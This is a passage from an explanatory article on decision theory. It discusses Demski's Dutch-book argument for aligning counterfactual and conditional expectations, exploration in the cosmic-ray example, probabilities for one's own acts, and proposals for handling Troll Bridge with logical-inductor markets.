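If the action has positive probability only because of exploration, the loss may no longer be certain. Suppose the agent takes the action only when a rule forces it to, on one day in ten, and the rule does not also make it sell the contract. On the other nine days, the agent sells the contract and loses 0.1. On the forced day, it keeps the contract, which cost 0.2 and pays 5 on average. Its average gain is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.39 a day.

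Demski accepts that the bookmaker does not exploit this agent, but replies that he is criticizing the advice the decision theory gives. If the agent asked whether to take the action with or without selling the contract, a theory that used the higher expectation would tell it to sell. This is a weaker criticism, since the agent avoids the loss, but only because it doesn't get to follow the advice.

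A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* gave a variant of the cliff-walker's brain lesion in which conditional and counterfactual expectations seem right to differ. An agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. If a cosmic ray hits the agent, it loses a further 1,000. Since the agent prefers left, it might go right only if a ray has disrupted its program. Its conditional expectation for going right is then about −1,010, though an undamaged agent that went right would lose only 10.

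The commenter added that the bets could change the decision. If the agent could pay 1 for a contract worth 12 when it goes right unharmed, going right would bring 1 in total and become the best choice. A right turn would then no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray. Demski proposed making the bets smaller than the differences in payoff between the actions, so that they do not affect the choice.

The example also shows when exploration brings the two expectations together. Suppose a ray strikes with a probability of one in a million and always makes the agent turn right. The conditional expectation then depends on how many other right turns exploration provides:

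| Probability of a forced right turn | Share of right turns due to a ray | Conditional expectation for going right |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99.9% | about −1,009 |
| One in a million | 50% | about −510 |
| One in a hundred | 0.01% | about −10.1 |

Frequent exploration makes the conditional expectation almost equal to the loss for a healthy agent, because nearly all right turns are then unrelated to rays. If the exploration rate falls towards zero while the malfunction rate stays the same, the conditional expectation drifts back towards −1,010. Density-zero exploration can therefore keep a conditional well defined but make it a poor guide to the results of a deliberate choice. Frequent exploration helps only if a forced action has the same results as a chosen one, which is not the case in Troll Bridge.

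### Probabilities for one's own acts

A causal decision theorist can reply that an agent which knows how it decides should know what it will do. Every other action then has probability zero, and the Dutch book argument applies only to the action taken. In Newcomb's problem, for example, causal and evidential theorists agree about what an agent gets if it takes both boxes but disagree about what it would get by taking only box B, which the causal agent is sure it will not do.

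Demski answers that a logical inductor is usually uncertain which of the agent's expectations will turn out highest, so it does not know in advance what the agent will choose. He adds that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents who are unsure what they will do.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent cannot have probabilities for its own actions, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek have argued that it can. One argument against such probabilities is that a bet that pays me $100 if I raise my arm gives me a reason to raise it, so the price I would pay for the bet is a poor guide to how likely I was to raise it beforehand. Demski's small stakes are meant to avoid this problem, but even a tiny bet can decide between two options that are otherwise equally good.

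A logical inductor partly avoids the difficulty. Its price for "Aₙ = 5" comes from traders who bet on the agent's program, so it exists whether or not the agent could sensibly bet on itself. The agent still has to decide whether to use that price when it deliberates.

A related proposal is that agents should not treat their choices as evidence about anything in the past. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing the final chapter of Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, notes that even evidential decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the choice would not be evidence about the prediction. Ahmed finds the arguments for this requirement unconvincing, and Schwarz agrees with much of his criticism.

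### Counterfactuals that agree with conditionals in practice

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski tries to reconcile Troll Bridge with the Dutch book argument, which suggests that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones. In Troll Bridge, an agent that calculates its counterfactuals by conditioning stays off a safe bridge because of a proof that crossing is bad, which suggests that an agent should not calculate them that way.

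Following Sam Eisenstat, he starts by treating counterfactuals as subjective, as many people treat probabilities. Probability theory requires a person's beliefs to fit together but leaves open what they should believe about the weather. The basic requirement for counterfactuals is that if the agent believes B would lead to A, and B happens, then A must happen too. When B is an action, the agent can therefore test the counterfactual by taking it.

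Demski proposes that the conditional and counterfactual expectations should agree in real situations but may differ in hypothetical ones. In Troll Bridge, suppose both expectations for crossing are +10. The argument against crossing starts by assuming that PA proves crossing leads to −10. Under that assumption, the conditional expectation falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at +10. The agent then crosses for a good reason and the bridge holds. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore no longer imply that it does, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without the proof, the conditional expectation also stays at +10, and the two expectations never actually disagree.

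He does not want to force exploration, since it would eventually include fatal actions. He expects the value of information to motivate exploration instead. If the expectations for some action keep differing, a patient agent has a reason to test which is right, provided it does not fear a trap. If the agent is impatient or afraid, the expectations may differ forever. This argument would not apply to the basic logical-inductor agent, since it considers only the current day's utility.

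Demski's main unsolved problem is how to make the counterfactuals learn the right values. He illustrates it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which one box holds $1 and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the other if the agent will take only that one. Suppose the market gives this choice a probability of one half. Traders who treat the prediction as fixed disagree with traders who treat it as following the choice:

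| Traders' view of the prediction | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $5 | $6 |
| Follows the choice | $10 | $1 |

The second group is right about whichever option the agent takes. But suppose the market trades on counterfactuals directly and never refunds a bet. The agent takes one box and receives $10. Traders who treat the prediction as fixed conclude that taking both would have brought $11. If they have most of the money, $11 becomes the market price, and anyone who bet that taking both would have brought $1 probably loses that bet permanently.

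Refunding bets on the option not taken would solve this, because the second group would win its bet on the $10 and lose nothing on the other option. Such refunds protect the wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem, but here they would let traders with the correct view gain money from experience.

Demski therefore considers a new kind of conditional contract, which traders must buy whole because they cannot assemble it from ordinary shares. A proof that crossing destroys the bridge would not automatically fix the contract's price. Traders who relied on the proof would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded. He admits this sounds like a "huge hack", and thinks the agent would probably still need the chicken rule to keep the conditions possible.

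One commenter objected that if the agent gets its counterfactuals from some system X, the troll could blow up the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the original Troll Bridge argument could be repeated with X in place of PA. Demski replied that this fails if X is too weak to carry out the argument. He conceded that a market might learn to reason like PA and become vulnerable again, depending on how wealth was initially divided among traders. His proposal allows a rational agent to cross the bridge, but he has no system that rules out the reasoning that keeps it from crossing.
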